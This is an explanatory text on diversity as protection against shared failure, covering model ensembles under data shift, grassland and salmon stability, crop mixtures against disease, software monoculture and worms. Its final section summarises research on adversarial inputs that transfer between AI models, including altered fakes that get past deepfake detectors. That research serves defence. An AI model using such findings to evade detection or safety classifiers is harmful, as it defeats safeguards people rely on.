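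The warning can also fail badly. In simulations of moving robots, Quint tested whether the members' uncertainty could separate unfamiliar movements from familiar ones. When one of each was compared, uncertainty was higher for the unfamiliar movement at least 98% of the time for three robots, but only 34% of the time for a humanoid. An alarm based on uncertainty would therefore have done worse than chance for the humanoid. On ImageNet, a simpler score based on an image's distance from the training data recognised unfamiliar images better than Quint's method.

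Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, keep the models as they are and change only how much weight each one gets in the average. "Satisficing" means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible. The developer first sets an acceptable error τ for the usual mix of cases. The *fragility* κ of a set of weights is the smallest number for which

error on a new mix ≤ τ + κ × distance of the new mix from the usual one

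holds for every mix of classes. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. The method finds the mix that is worst for the current weights, adjusts the weights to do better on it, and repeats.

Suppose 90% of cases are common and 10% are rare. Model A has an error of 5% on common cases and 60% on rare ones, and model B has 15% and 25%. On the usual mix, A's error is 10.5% and B's is 16%. But if τ is 20%, A's fragility is about 0.245 and B's about 0.023, so A's guarantee weakens more than ten times as fast as B's when rare cases become more frequent. A developer who expects the mix to change should give B more weight than its accuracy on the usual mix suggests.

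Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models in this way. When a test on movie reviews contained only the hardest class, their method was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the best rival method and 25.1% for equal weights. On online comments, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 57.7% to 59.7%. On news headlines from later years, accuracy in the worst year rose only from 77.0% to 77.2%.

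The advantage over the best single model was smaller, averaging 2.8 points on a question-sorting task and between 0.4 and 0.6 points on the other three, and it required running eight models. A higher τ makes the ensemble less accurate when the data doesn't change. The theory covers only changes in how common each class is. It doesn't apply if cows start to appear on beaches, because that raises the error within a class.

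### Test the ensemble under several kinds of change

An ensemble can handle one kind of change well and another badly, so a developer should set aside data for several kinds before training.

| Kind of change | Example for the cow classifier | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged input | Blur, fog and noise at several strengths | How fast accuracy and calibration get worse |
| New mix of cases | A later year, another region, or mostly camels | Whether the ensemble depends on common cases |
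| Broken shortcut | Cows on sand and camels on grass | Whether all members fail together |
| Unfamiliar object | Horses | Whether the ensemble raises an alarm |

The developer should keep at least one kind of changed data out of every decision until the final test. If the developer trains the members to disagree on blurred images, good results on blur are weak evidence of how well the ensemble will handle fog or horses. Quint followed a strict version of this rule by choosing all the settings using only familiar data.

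The developer should compare the ensemble mainly with a single model that uses the same amount of compute, and also with the ensemble's best individual member. For an ensemble of five, the single model would be a larger network with about five times the compute of one member, including the compute used to adjust its confidence. Training and running compute should be compared separately, since a method like Quint's reduces only training compute. The developer can also plot accuracy on ordinary data against accuracy on shifted data for several single models and check whether the ensemble lies above their line. Training each system several times will show whether a difference of half a point is more than luck.

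For each kind of change, the report should give accuracy, calibration error and joint errors, the number of cases that all members get wrong. Suppose each of five members is wrong on 200 of 1,000 beach photographs. In one ensemble all five are wrong on the same 200, and in another they are all wrong on only 20. If a person checks every photograph on which the members disagree, the first ensemble lets 200 mistakes through and the second only 20. The second also creates more work, because its members' other 900 errors fall on at least 225 photographs, which the person must check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed mistake does.

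## Mix species and populations that respond differently to stress

A meadow, like an ensemble, can have many members that all fail under the same conditions. If its ten grasses all have shallow roots, one dry summer can wither them all. If a few have deep roots, those can keep growing and may spread into the space the others leave. The *insurance hypothesis* is that a variety of species protects an ecosystem's total output in this way. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau expressed the idea mathematically in 1999.

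### Two grasses in one field

Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. A field of grass A yields 100 tonnes of hay in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, while a field of grass B does the reverse.

| What grows in the field | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Only B | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Half A, half B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Whichever grass suits the year takes over | 100 | 100 | 100 |

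Yachi and Loreau distinguished two benefits, a steadier output and a higher average. Giving each grass half the field only steadies the output. If the better-suited grass takes over each year, the average rises too. Real grasses usually fall between these two cases, because the better-suited grass can't fill a whole field in one season. The mechanism resembles bet-hedging, except that the variety is between species instead of among one parent's offspring.

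A third grass adds nothing if it yields the same as A every year. One that yields 90 tonnes every year adds nothing as long as A or B yields more, but it becomes the best grass in a cold year when A and B each produce only 10. In Yachi and Loreau's model, average output levels off as the number of species grows, and it levels off sooner when the species' responses vary more.

### Averaging and compensation

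The responses of most pairs of species fall somewhere between identical and exactly opposite. Suppose two grasses each yield an average of 50 tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. As with the orchards, how much their total yield varies depends on the correlation between their yields.

| Correlation between the grasses | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 28 |
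| −0.5 | 20 |
| −1 | 0 |

Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, distinguishes two reasons a mixture can be steadier. One is the *portfolio effect*, in which the species' independent fluctuations partly cancel, as in an investor's mixed holdings. The other is compensation, in which one species gains because another loses, for example by using the water its neighbour no longer takes. Compensation makes the covariance between species negative.

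A single measure can cover both effects. Liang, Cappelli and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers Modulate Effects of Plant Diversity on Community Stability*, define

asynchrony = sum of the species' standard deviations / standard deviation of the total

Asynchrony is the sum of the species' standard deviations divided by the standard deviation of their total. For the two grasses, it is 1 if they are perfectly correlated, 1.41 if they are independent, and 2 if their correlation is −0.5. Ecologists often measure stability as the average divided by the standard deviation, so the stability of the total is the stability of the species multiplied by their asynchrony. Each grass here has a stability of 50/20, or 2.5, so an independent pair has a stability of 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

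### Many species with the same weakness

How reliably a group of species does a job depends on how differently they respond to stress, as well as on how many there are. Suppose ten kinds of bee pollinate an orchard, but none flies below 12°C. A week below that temperature during blossom would stop all ten. An orchard with only two kinds could still be pollinated that week if one of them flew in the cold.

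*Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003) introduced the term *response diversity* for differences in how species that contribute to the same function react to environmental change. The ten bees provide redundancy but no response diversity to cold. They might still differ in how they respond to a pesticide or a parasite, so an orchard owner has to assess each stress separately.

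Microbiologists can now measure redundancy and insurance separately. *The illusion of functional stability*, a 2026 study of microbes in linked natural and engineered waters, measures both how many microbes carry the genes for a job and how differently those microbes change their gene activity when conditions vary. It finds that redundancy and insurance do not reliably occur together. Many microbes may carry the same useful gene, but they provide little insurance if they all switch it off in the same conditions.

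### From a drought to a randomised experiment

*Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (Tilman and Downing, 1994) provides the best-known early field evidence. During the 11-year study in Minnesota, the area had its most severe drought in 50 years. Plots that had more species before the drought resisted it better, with the first few species making the most difference.

But the 207 plots were not originally set up to test diversity. Researchers had given them different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser, which changed the number of species. Fertiliser also changes how much plants grow and which ones dominate, and either change could affect drought resistance. Huston (1997) argued in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments* that unintended differences of this kind had caused the gains that several experiments attributed to diversity. Tilman replied that the benefit of diversity remained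 after adjusting for up to 20 other variables, but accepted that other explanations are always possible when a study does not directly control diversity.

Huston also pointed out that a plot with more species is more likely to contain a particularly hardy or productive one, which ecologists call the *sampling effect*. If an experimenter picks species at random from a list of 18, a one-species plot has a 6% chance of containing the hardiest, while a 16-species plot has an 89% chance. The richer plots would then do better on average even if the other 15 species contributed nothing.

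As with mixtures of language models, this counts against diversity only if someone can tell in advance which member is best. If nobody can, sowing many species is a sensible way to include the hardiest.

In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) controlled diversity directly by sowing 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. They chose each plot's species at random from 18 perennials and weeded out other plants three or four times a year. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the ten years of measurements.

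The 16-species plots were about 70% more stable than the one-species plots. Stability rises with the square root of the effective number of species, so the sixteen species steadied growth about as much as three equally common species that fluctuated independently would have. Tilman and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit whether they measured stability over two, five or ten years. Stability also increased with root mass and was lower in plots with legumes.

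Random sowing answers the objection about fertiliser, but it does not remove the sampling effect. Symstad and Chapin (2003) report that in experiments at this site, sampling explained much of the link between diversity and plant growth in the first three years. By the fifth and sixth years, the results fitted better with *complementarity*, in which different species use different resources and so use more in total. These results concern the amount of growth, not its stability. The 70% figure compares mixtures with the average one-species plot, so a farmer who knew which species was steadiest might gain less from mixing.

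Species loss in nature also differs from random loss. According to *The Ecological and Societal Consequences of Biodiversity Loss* (2022), extra nutrients usually let a few fast-growing or tall plants crowd out the rest, and rare species are more at risk of disappearing. Losing a plant species that makes up 1% of a meadow hardly changes that year's hay yield. But during the Minnesota drought, some species became more abundant than they had ever been before it, which they couldn't have done if they had already disappeared.

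### The salmon of Bristol Bay

Differences within a species can also provide insurance. The sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska belong to several hundred populations, because each fish returns to spawn where it was born. In 2010, Daniel Schindler and colleagues examined this stock using five decades of data on the number, age and timing of returning fish, according to Scientific American.

The spawning grounds range from small streams to lake beaches, so a dry summer that harms one may leave another unaffected. The fish also spend different numbers of years in fresh water and at sea, so a bad year in the ocean slightly reduces the number of fish that return in each of several later years instead of ruining a single year's return.

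Schindler and colleagues estimated that with a single population, the bay's yearly return would vary 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have to close ten times as often. By the formula for the effective number, about five independent populations would give the same 2.2-fold reduction in variability. The bay's several hundred populations therefore stabilize the return much less than that many independent populations would, but still enough to make closures rare.

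Counting species does not show whether an ecosystem has lost the insurance that diverse populations provide. Bristol Bay, for example, could lose most of its spawning populations of sockeye salmon and still have the species. Scientific American reports that populations may be going extinct 1,000 times as fast as species.

### May's limit for large webs

In 1972, Robert May showed mathematically that large, randomly connected ecosystems tend to be unstable, which seems to contradict the insurance hypothesis. A system is stable in May's sense if all its populations return to their previous balance after a small disturbance.

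Suppose that there are S species and that any two of them interact with probability C. The effects of one species on another are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so σ measures the strength of the interactions. If each species would recover at rate d on its own, then a large system is almost certainly stable if

σ × √(S × C) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger than d. Each species is affected by about S × C others. Their random pushes partly cancel, so the combined push grows with the square root of that number. When it exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance can grow.

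With 100 species, a tenth of all pairs linked and d equal to 1, σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 200 species, the limit falls to 0.22. Stability also depends on how the links are arranged. In May's example, 12 species with 15% of pairs linked at random are almost never stable. If the same number of links joins species only within three separate groups of four, the system is stable 35% of the time.

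Real food webs are not random. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated the stability of 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land. Neither the number of species nor the share of species pairs that were linked was detectably related to stability, and May's combined measure explained only 4% of the differences in stability between webs.

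To find out why, Jacquet and colleagues scrambled one feature of the webs at a time. Real webs have a few strong links and many weak ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a bell-shaped distribution, May's measure explained 64% of the differences, and more complex webs were less stable. The pairing of effects between predator and prey also mattered. If a rise in hares feeds more lynx, and more lynx eat more hares, the two effects have opposite signs and dampen the disturbance. For effects that average zero, the limit becomes

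σ × √(S × C) × (1 + ρ) < d

where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair. If ρ is −0.5, the limit on σ in the 100-species example doubles to 0.63.

Weak links don't always help. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* proves that in its model of predators and prey, a large share of weak interactions makes stability less likely. The 116 food webs are also a biased sample, since researchers can only measure ecosystems that have survived. They show that size alone doesn't make a web unstable, but not that adding species to a particular web is safe.

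### Steady totals from unsteady populations

May's result concerns the recovery of every population, while the insurance hypothesis concerns their total. The total can become steadier even as the individual populations become less steady. In the field where the better-suited grass takes over each year, the harvest is always 100 tonnes, but each grass swings between 100 tonnes and almost nothing, whereas neither fell below 40 tonnes when grown alone.

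Tilman shows how both effects follow from the way a species' variance depends on its abundance:

variance = c × (average abundance)^z

If z is 2, a species that is half as common has half the standard deviation. If z is 1, it has half the variance, so its standard deviation falls by only 29%. Suppose that N independent, equally common species share a fixed total. Compared with one species growing alone,

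stability of the total is multiplied by N^((z − 1)/2)

stability of each species is multiplied by N^(z/2 − 1)

| z | Stability of the total with 16 species | Stability of each species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 0.25 times |
| 1.3 | 1.5 times | 0.38 times |
| 1.6 | 2.3 times | 0.57 times |
| 2 | 4.0 times | 1.0 times |

Measured values of z usually lie between 1 and 2, a range in which mixing species makes the total more stable but individual species less stable. It was about 1.3 in the Minnesota drought plots, and averaged 1.5 for 263 moth species and 1.8 for 97 aphid species. In the randomised grassland experiment, z was 1.6, and individual species became less stable as the number of species rose. The total's stability increased by less than the 2.3-fold in the table, probably because a few species supplied most of the growth.

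Compensation contributed less than averaging in these grasslands. In the 207 drought plots, negative covariances between species reduced the variance of total growth by a fifth. But in three of the four fields these covariances weakened as the number of species rose, so they can't explain why total growth was steadier in plots with more species. Compensation didn't increase with the number of species in the randomised experiment either. There, the benefit came from averaging and from greater growth, since 16-species plots produced almost three times as much plant matter as one-species plots.

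*Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* (Pan, Hautier and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for single populations to more than 8,000 plots on five continents. On average, populations were less stable in plots with more species, provided that the average gave common species more weight. An unweighted average counts a rare species as much as a dominant one, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. Total growth could still be steadier in plots with more species, so the finding is not evidence against the insurance hypothesis. But it matters to anyone trying to keep one particular species abundant.

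### Insects, fungi and Finnish wildlife

Most of these experiments varied only the plants, but Liang and colleagues also varied the insects and fungi that feed on them. In 33 plots of the Minnesota experiment, they treated small areas with insecticide, leaf fungicide, soil fungicide, all three or none, and measured plant growth from 2009 to 2023.

Together, the three treatments raised average growth by 24% and its standard deviation by 33%. The ratio of average to standard deviation therefore fell by about 6%, which was not a statistically significant change. More plant species made growth steadier with or without the treatments.

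The species' growth rose and fell more closely together when their enemies were gone. In the 16-species plots, asynchrony was about 19% higher where the insects and fungi remained. The difference appeared only in the full 15 years of data, not in the first five or ten. Liang and colleagues conclude that losing these consumers can destabilise plant communities. Their data support a change in synchrony but do not show that total growth became less stable. The researchers measured the plants' response but did not count the insects and fungi, and a fence kept out deer.

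A 2025 study covered 900 species in Finland over 20 years, including birds, butterflies, mammals and freshwater plankton. Communities with more species were more stable, according to *Diversity is key to ecosystem stability*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study. The number of species mattered most for stability in some groups, and the variety of their traits mattered most in others. The communities at greatest risk had few species that were all much alike, such as birds that eat only insects.

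The study was observational, so other differences between places could explain part of the pattern. Traits such as diet are only a rough guide to response diversity. A bird that eats berries may survive a summer without insects, but it does not replace an insect-eater in controlling pests.

### When drought hits every species

The insurance that diversity provides is most valuable in the worst years, which are also when it is most likely to fail. Suppose ten plants need different minimum amounts of rain, spread evenly from 210 to 300 millimetres. If 250 millimetres fall, half of the plants survive. If only 200 fall, none do, and ten more plants with needs in the same range would not help. A manager therefore needs species that can survive conditions the existing ones cannot.

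If the correlation among ten species rises from 0.1 in ordinary years to 0.6 under extreme stress, their effective number falls from 5.3 to 1.6. Past records may not show this danger, because a correlation averaged over 30 years with a single severe drought would mostly reflect the ordinary years.

Grassland experiments suggest that droughts weaken the protection diversity provides but don't remove it. In 2015, Forest Isbell and colleagues combined 46 experiments and compared growth in unusually dry or wet years with growth in normal ones. Growth changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32. If the species had been equally common and varied independently, each with a standard deviation proportional to its abundance, having sixteen times as many would have cut the change to a quarter rather than half. Probably the species responded in partly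 the same way, or a few of them dominated.

Single droughts have given less consistent results. In one experiment discussed by Tilman and colleagues, an artificial eight-week drought reduced growth by the same proportion regardless of the number of species. Plots with more species had been growing more, so their absolute loss was larger. However, their growth had been steadier than that of the other plots over the four years before the drought.

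Climate can also affect how strongly diversity stabilizes an ecosystem. *Does biodiversity stabilize real-world ecosystems?* describes records of more than 6,000 plant species at 36 American sites. More diverse vegetation was more stable in areas of one square metre, in plots of 400 square metres and across whole sites. At the two smaller scales, the benefit was weaker where rainfall was more concentrated in one season. This fits the idea that strong seasonality makes species fluctuate together, but each site had only four to eight years of data, too few to include many extremes. There is even less evidence on heatwaves without drought.

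Human management may also synchronise populations. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90% of Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States, became more synchronised over 40 years. Hatchery breeding increased over the same period. The less disturbed populations of Bristol Bay showed no such overall change. The comparison can't prove that hatcheries were the cause, but fish that grow up together in a hatchery and leave it at the same time face the same risks.

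*Weakened portfolio effects in California's recently collapsed Central Valley fall-run Chinook salmon* (Carlson and Satterthwaite, 2010) found that differences between populations were providing less protection than before. The fishery closed in the late 2000s. Salmon can still be present in all the rivers that once spread the risk, even after most of the protection is gone.

### What to measure and what to protect

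A manager should first decide whether the aim is a steady total across species or the survival of a particular one. A rancher can accept large swings in the amount of each grass if there is enough fodder every year, but the manager of a reserve for a rare orchid can't accept such swings in the orchid, and adding competitors might make it less secure.

A manager who cares about the total should record each species or population separately every year. The total alone can't show whether it is steady because many members offset one another or because one member has happened to do well so far. With separate records, the manager can calculate asynchrony and detect a decline before a bad year exposes it. Unusually bad years need a separate comparison because those are the years when diversity has to protect the total.

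Suppose that a meadow has three main plants and that the manager has records from ordinary and drought years.

| Plant | Ordinary year | Drought year |
|---|---|---|
| Fescue | 70 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Clover | 25 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Sedge | 5 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Total | 100 tonnes | 40 tonnes |

The sedge supplies 5% of the fodder in an ordinary year but more than a third in a drought. Someone who ranked the plants by their usual yield would drop the sedge first. If the other plants did not make up the difference, losing it would cut the drought harvest from 40 tonnes to 25.

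Elmqvist and colleagues recommend paying special attention to response diversity when planning how to manage and restore ecosystems. For a meadow, that means protecting the plants that grow in bad years and limiting fertiliser that lets a few species crowd out the rest. For salmon, it means keeping many different spawning grounds open, because a river that produces few fish today may do well when the climate changes. It also means setting catch limits that protect the small populations as well as the total.

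Walker, Crepin and colleagues argue that people can no longer take response diversity for granted and must actively design and manage it. A manager who wants to add a species should therefore test it under the stress that the existing species handle worst. Even a good mixture has a limit, so a rancher whose plants all fail below 200 millimetres of rain also needs stored hay or pasture in another region.

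## Protect a population from an enemy that spreads and adapts

Growing the same grass on every farm can make a disease more severe, but not a drought. Infected plants spread the disease to their neighbours, and more of them catch it if they are all equally vulnerable. Diseases also evolve, and a strain that can attack the most common variety has the most hosts, so it leaves the most descendants. Computer criminals have a similar reason to study the software that most people use. A mixture of varieties can therefore help more against a disease than against a drought, because it can stop an outbreak as well as limit the loss, but it can lose its effect as the disease evolves.

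### The threshold in a mixed field

Suppose that in a uniform field each infected plant infects four others. Epidemiologists call this figure the *reproduction number*, R. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Now the farmer mixes four varieties in equal shares, and the strain can attack only one of them. Its spores reach as many plants as before, but three-quarters of those plants resist, so each infected plant infects only one other. If the strain evolves to attack a second variety, the number rises to two. In general,

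R in the mixture = R in a uniform field × (varieties the strain can attack / varieties in the mixture)

| Varieties the strain can attack | R | New infections in the tenth round, from one plant |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 | 1 |
| Two of four | 2 | 1,024 |
| Three of four | 3 | 59,049 |
| All four | 4 | 1,048,576 |

Four varieties are barely enough to contain the first strain. With five, R would be 0.8, and an outbreak that began with 100 infected plants would end with a total of about 500 infected.

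The formula assumes that spores land at random across the mixture. Most spores travel only a short way, so planting the four varieties in separate blocks gives much less protection, because R stays close to 4 inside the block that the strain can attack. *Dilution* of the vulnerable plants is also only one of three ways mixtures slow an epidemic, according to *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control*. Resistant plants act as a barrier to spores, and a failed attack can trigger a plant's defences and protect it against strains that would normally infect it.

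The number of varieties a farmer needs depends on what it costs a strain to attack more of them. In the model in *Host mixtures for plant disease control*, competition favours strains that can attack an intermediate number of varieties. For example, suppose each extra variety that a strain can attack makes it multiply 30% less on all of them. If it can attack v varieties out of n, then

R = 4 × (v / n) × 0.7^(v − 1)

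In a mixture of four varieties, R is 1 for a strain that attacks one variety, 1.4 for two, 1.47 for three and 1.37 for all four, so the strain that attacks three spreads fastest. The farmer needs six varieties to bring R below 1 for every strain. If each additional variety a strain can attack reduces its reproduction by only 10%, the farmer needs sixteen. If there is no reduction, no number of varieties is enough, because a strain can attack all of them without reproducing any less.

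### Potatoes, maize and bananas

When potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, many of the country's poor lived almost entirely on one variety of potato, the Lumper. Its plants were practically clones, because farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber. The blight ruined a large part of the 1845 crop and most of the next year's. About a million people died in the resulting famine, and at least a million more emigrated.

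More varieties of potato might have made little difference to the famine, though it is a popular argument for growing them. The varieties that Europeans grew at the time had little resistance to the blight. The blight also destroyed potatoes in Belgium and the Netherlands, where people depended on them less and far fewer died. The Irish poor needed a second staple food and much better relief from their government.

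The maize fields in the American epidemic of 1970 were less varied than they looked. To produce hybrid seed, a company has to stop one parent plant from pollinating itself. Removing the pollen-bearing tassels takes a lot of labour, so most companies used plants that made no working pollen because of a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. The trait lies in the mitochondria, which a plant inherits only from its mother. Farmers planted about 67 million acres of maize that year, about 85% of it with this cytoplasm.

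A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight produced a toxin that specifically damaged these mitochondria. The United States lost about 15% of its crop, worth roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farms lost far more. The hybrids came from many companies and differed in their nuclear genes, so counting hybrids would not have revealed the danger. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that maize with this cytoplasm was unusually vulnerable to leaf blight, but the new strain did not cause widespread damage in the United States until 1970. Seed companies then went back to removing tassels, and the epidemic ended within about two years. Maize growers could recover quickly because they buy new seed every year.

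Banana growers can't replace their plants so easily. Exporters relied on a variety called Gros Michel until the 1950s, but a soil fungus wiped it out on plantation after plantation. The industry switched to Cavendish bananas, which resist that strain and now supply nearly all exports. Another strain of the fungus, *tropical race 4* or TR4, kills Cavendish. It can survive in soil for decades, and no treatment cures an infected plant.

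TR4 has now reached Ecuador, the largest banana exporter. Diario Correo, a local newspaper, dates the first case to September 2025. A second was reported in July 2026 in the southern province of El Oro (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). Growers asked for stronger precautions ahead of El Niño (ABC Color, 2026, *Bananeros de Ecuador piden reforzar medidas contra plaga Fusarium*). In an interview, the specialist Freddy Magdama warned of failures in containment and said that El Niño could speed the spread (Zumba, 2026, *Freddy Magdama*). In late September the authorities were still monitoring two outbreaks, both in El Oro (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*).

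In 2024 Australia approved a genetically modified Cavendish with a resistance gene from a wild banana. If every plantation adopted it, the industry would repeat the switch from Gros Michel. That switch gave growers decades of healthy bananas, but it left them just as exposed to the next strain.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The best-known field test of crop mixtures took place in Yunnan Province, China. In *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), Zhu and colleagues report that farmers planted mixtures in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. They grew glutinous rice, which is vulnerable to a fungal disease called rice blast, among more resistant hybrid rice. The researchers kept some single-variety plots for comparison.

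Blast on the vulnerable varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures, and these varieties yielded 89% more. The yield gain applies only to these varieties, and most of the harvest was hybrid rice. Spores drift between fields, so in an experiment this large, fewer probably reached the comparison plots than would reach a field in a uniform district. The results may therefore understate the benefit of mixing across a whole region.

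The drop in disease may not explain all of the extra yield. ECHOcommunity, a network for agricultural development, notes that the taller glutinous plants may also have caught more light in the mixtures. By the end of the experiment, the farmers had stopped using fungicides. They harvested by hand, which made it easy to keep the two kinds of grain apart, but this would be harder with a combine harvester. Not every combination of varieties controlled the disease.

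*Feet of clay* (Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, 2007) reports that the method spread from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002. That suggests farmers found it worthwhile, although rapid adoption is weaker evidence than a comparison with control plots.

Fang, Zhou and colleagues later tested how to design a mixture by varying the ratio of one glutinous variety to one hybrid (*Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*). Blast control improved as the share of hybrid rice grew, reaching 100% on the neck of the plant at about 12 hybrid plants to each glutinous one, and on the leaves at about 15 to one. All the mixtures produced more rice than the same land would have produced with the two varieties grown separately.

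These ratios fit the dilution formula, but the mixture mainly protects the rare variety. With 12.4 hybrid plants for every glutinous one, a strain that attacks only the glutinous rice can infect 7% of the plants, while a strain that attacks the hybrid can infect 93%, almost as many as in a uniform field. The mixture therefore depends on the hybrid staying resistant.

The best proportions for a mixture of two varieties depend on how the varieties differ, and are not always equal. In field tests on late blight, the disease behind the Irish potato famine, *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification* found that potato mixtures reduced disease more when they had more varieties and when those varieties differed more in resistance. The varieties' overall level of resistance had little influence on the reduction.

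### One operating system or many

Seven security experts applied the farming argument to computers in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They pointed out that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread so fast because the next computer was likely to have the same flaw as the last. Geer and colleagues accepted that spare computers protect against random faults, but argued that they don't protect against an attack that can reach all the spares. They urged governments to help break the monoculture.

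A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft released the report. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) recounts that Geer's employer, the security company @Stake, announced Geer's departure and said it did not share the report's views. Neither fact shows that the argument was wrong, and its weak points are technical.

Variety alone can stop a worm only if very few computers share the flaw it exploits. Suppose an infected computer contacts 1,000 others before someone disconnects it. If 94% of them have the flaw, R, the number of computers each infected one goes on to infect, is 940. If half of those users switch to another system, R falls to 470, and the worm still spreads explosively. For the worm to die out, R must fall below 1, which means fewer than one computer in 1,000 can have the flaw. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts, later conceded in *The Dangers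 of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that two systems are little better than one when compared with the hundreds of varieties in a potato field. A second operating system still limits the damage, because about half of the computers lack the flaw and keep working.

Schneier also argued that a single system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, had developed that point for the US Air Force, which planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

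| What the attacker exploits | Identical computers | Different computers |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting | Experts can get one configuration right | Staff have many configurations to get right |
| A flaw in the software | The flaw opens every computer | The flaw opens only some |
| Trust between computers | One set of flaws offers a way in | Each system offers its own way in |

The workshop's participants believed that wrong settings were the most common weakness, though they had no data. If they were correct, the Air Force was right to standardise. But the participants also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the settings were secure, and identical computers are most vulnerable to those. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) therefore recommend combining a monoculture with *automated diversity*. The computers run the same program, but each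 one randomly rearranges details that an attack depends on, such as where the program keeps its data in memory.

If the worm has to guess among 65,536 possible arrangements, R falls from 940 to 0.014 and the outbreak dies out. With only 256 arrangements, R would be 3.7 and the worm would keep spreading. This kind of variety adds little work because a machine produces it and the staff still manage one system. But a wrong guess usually crashes the program, so the defence turns a break-in into an outage. An outage is better than a break-in for an office computer, but possibly far worse for a computer that controls a weapon. Random rearrangement also can't help if the error is in what the program is meant to do, since every copy still does it. For the same reason, Birman and Schneider regard a widely used technical standard as itself a monoculture.

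Running identical copies of a program can even help defend them. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose dividing the monitoring for attacks among many copies of a program, with any copy that detects an attack alerting the rest. If checking the whole program would make it too slow, 1,000 copies could each check a thousandth of it. A warning about a flaw is useful to every copy because they all have the same flaw. The plan works only if warnings and repairs spread faster than the attack.

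### Altered inputs that fool many AI models

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an AI model gets it wrong. Inputs made to fool one model often *transfer*, meaning they also fool models that the attacker has never examined. A common explanation, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) discusses, is that models rely partly on patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. Models trained on similar data may pick up the same fragile patterns, even if they come from different companies. The paper adds that some adversarial inputs work in other ways.

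Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, altered 2,000 fake images to get past each of 60 detectors in turn, then tested the results on the other detectors. With one method of alteration, an average of 7% of the fakes that a detector had previously caught got past it, and with a second method, 20% did. Altered fakes transferred more often between detectors that had something in common.

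| What the two detectors shared | Extra transfer, first method | Extra transfer, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The same network design | 22 points | 13 points |
| The same kind of earlier training | 9 points | 21 points |
| The same fake images in training | 3 points | 19 points |

So the kind of difference that protects best depends on the attack. Someone who tested only the first attack would change the network design and might not change the training data.

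Average transfer also understates the danger from an attacker who can try many times. Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as getting through if at least one altered version of it worked, using only versions made on detectors with a different design and without the target's full training set. On average, 64% got through. That is an upper limit, since a real attacker would not know which version to send, but it shows that detectors with little in common still share many weaknesses.

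Developers can harden a model by including adversarial inputs in its training. This helps the individual model but may make hardened models more alike. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) altered images to fool one model and measured other models' accuracy on them.

| Model used to alter the images | Accuracy of ordinary models | Accuracy of hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 48% |
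| Hardened | 27% | 13% |

Hardened models resisted images designed to fool ordinary models better than ordinary models did, but they were far more vulnerable to images designed to fool other hardened models. If every developer hardens its models in the same way, an attacker can use any one of them to develop attacks on the others.

The size of this effect depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that large changes damage an image for every model and so exaggerate the shared weakness. They allowed changes only a quarter as large as Awad and colleagues did, and only about 6% of the images transferred among four hardened classifiers. But direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so the transfer rate is low partly because each classifier is hard to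 fool on its own.

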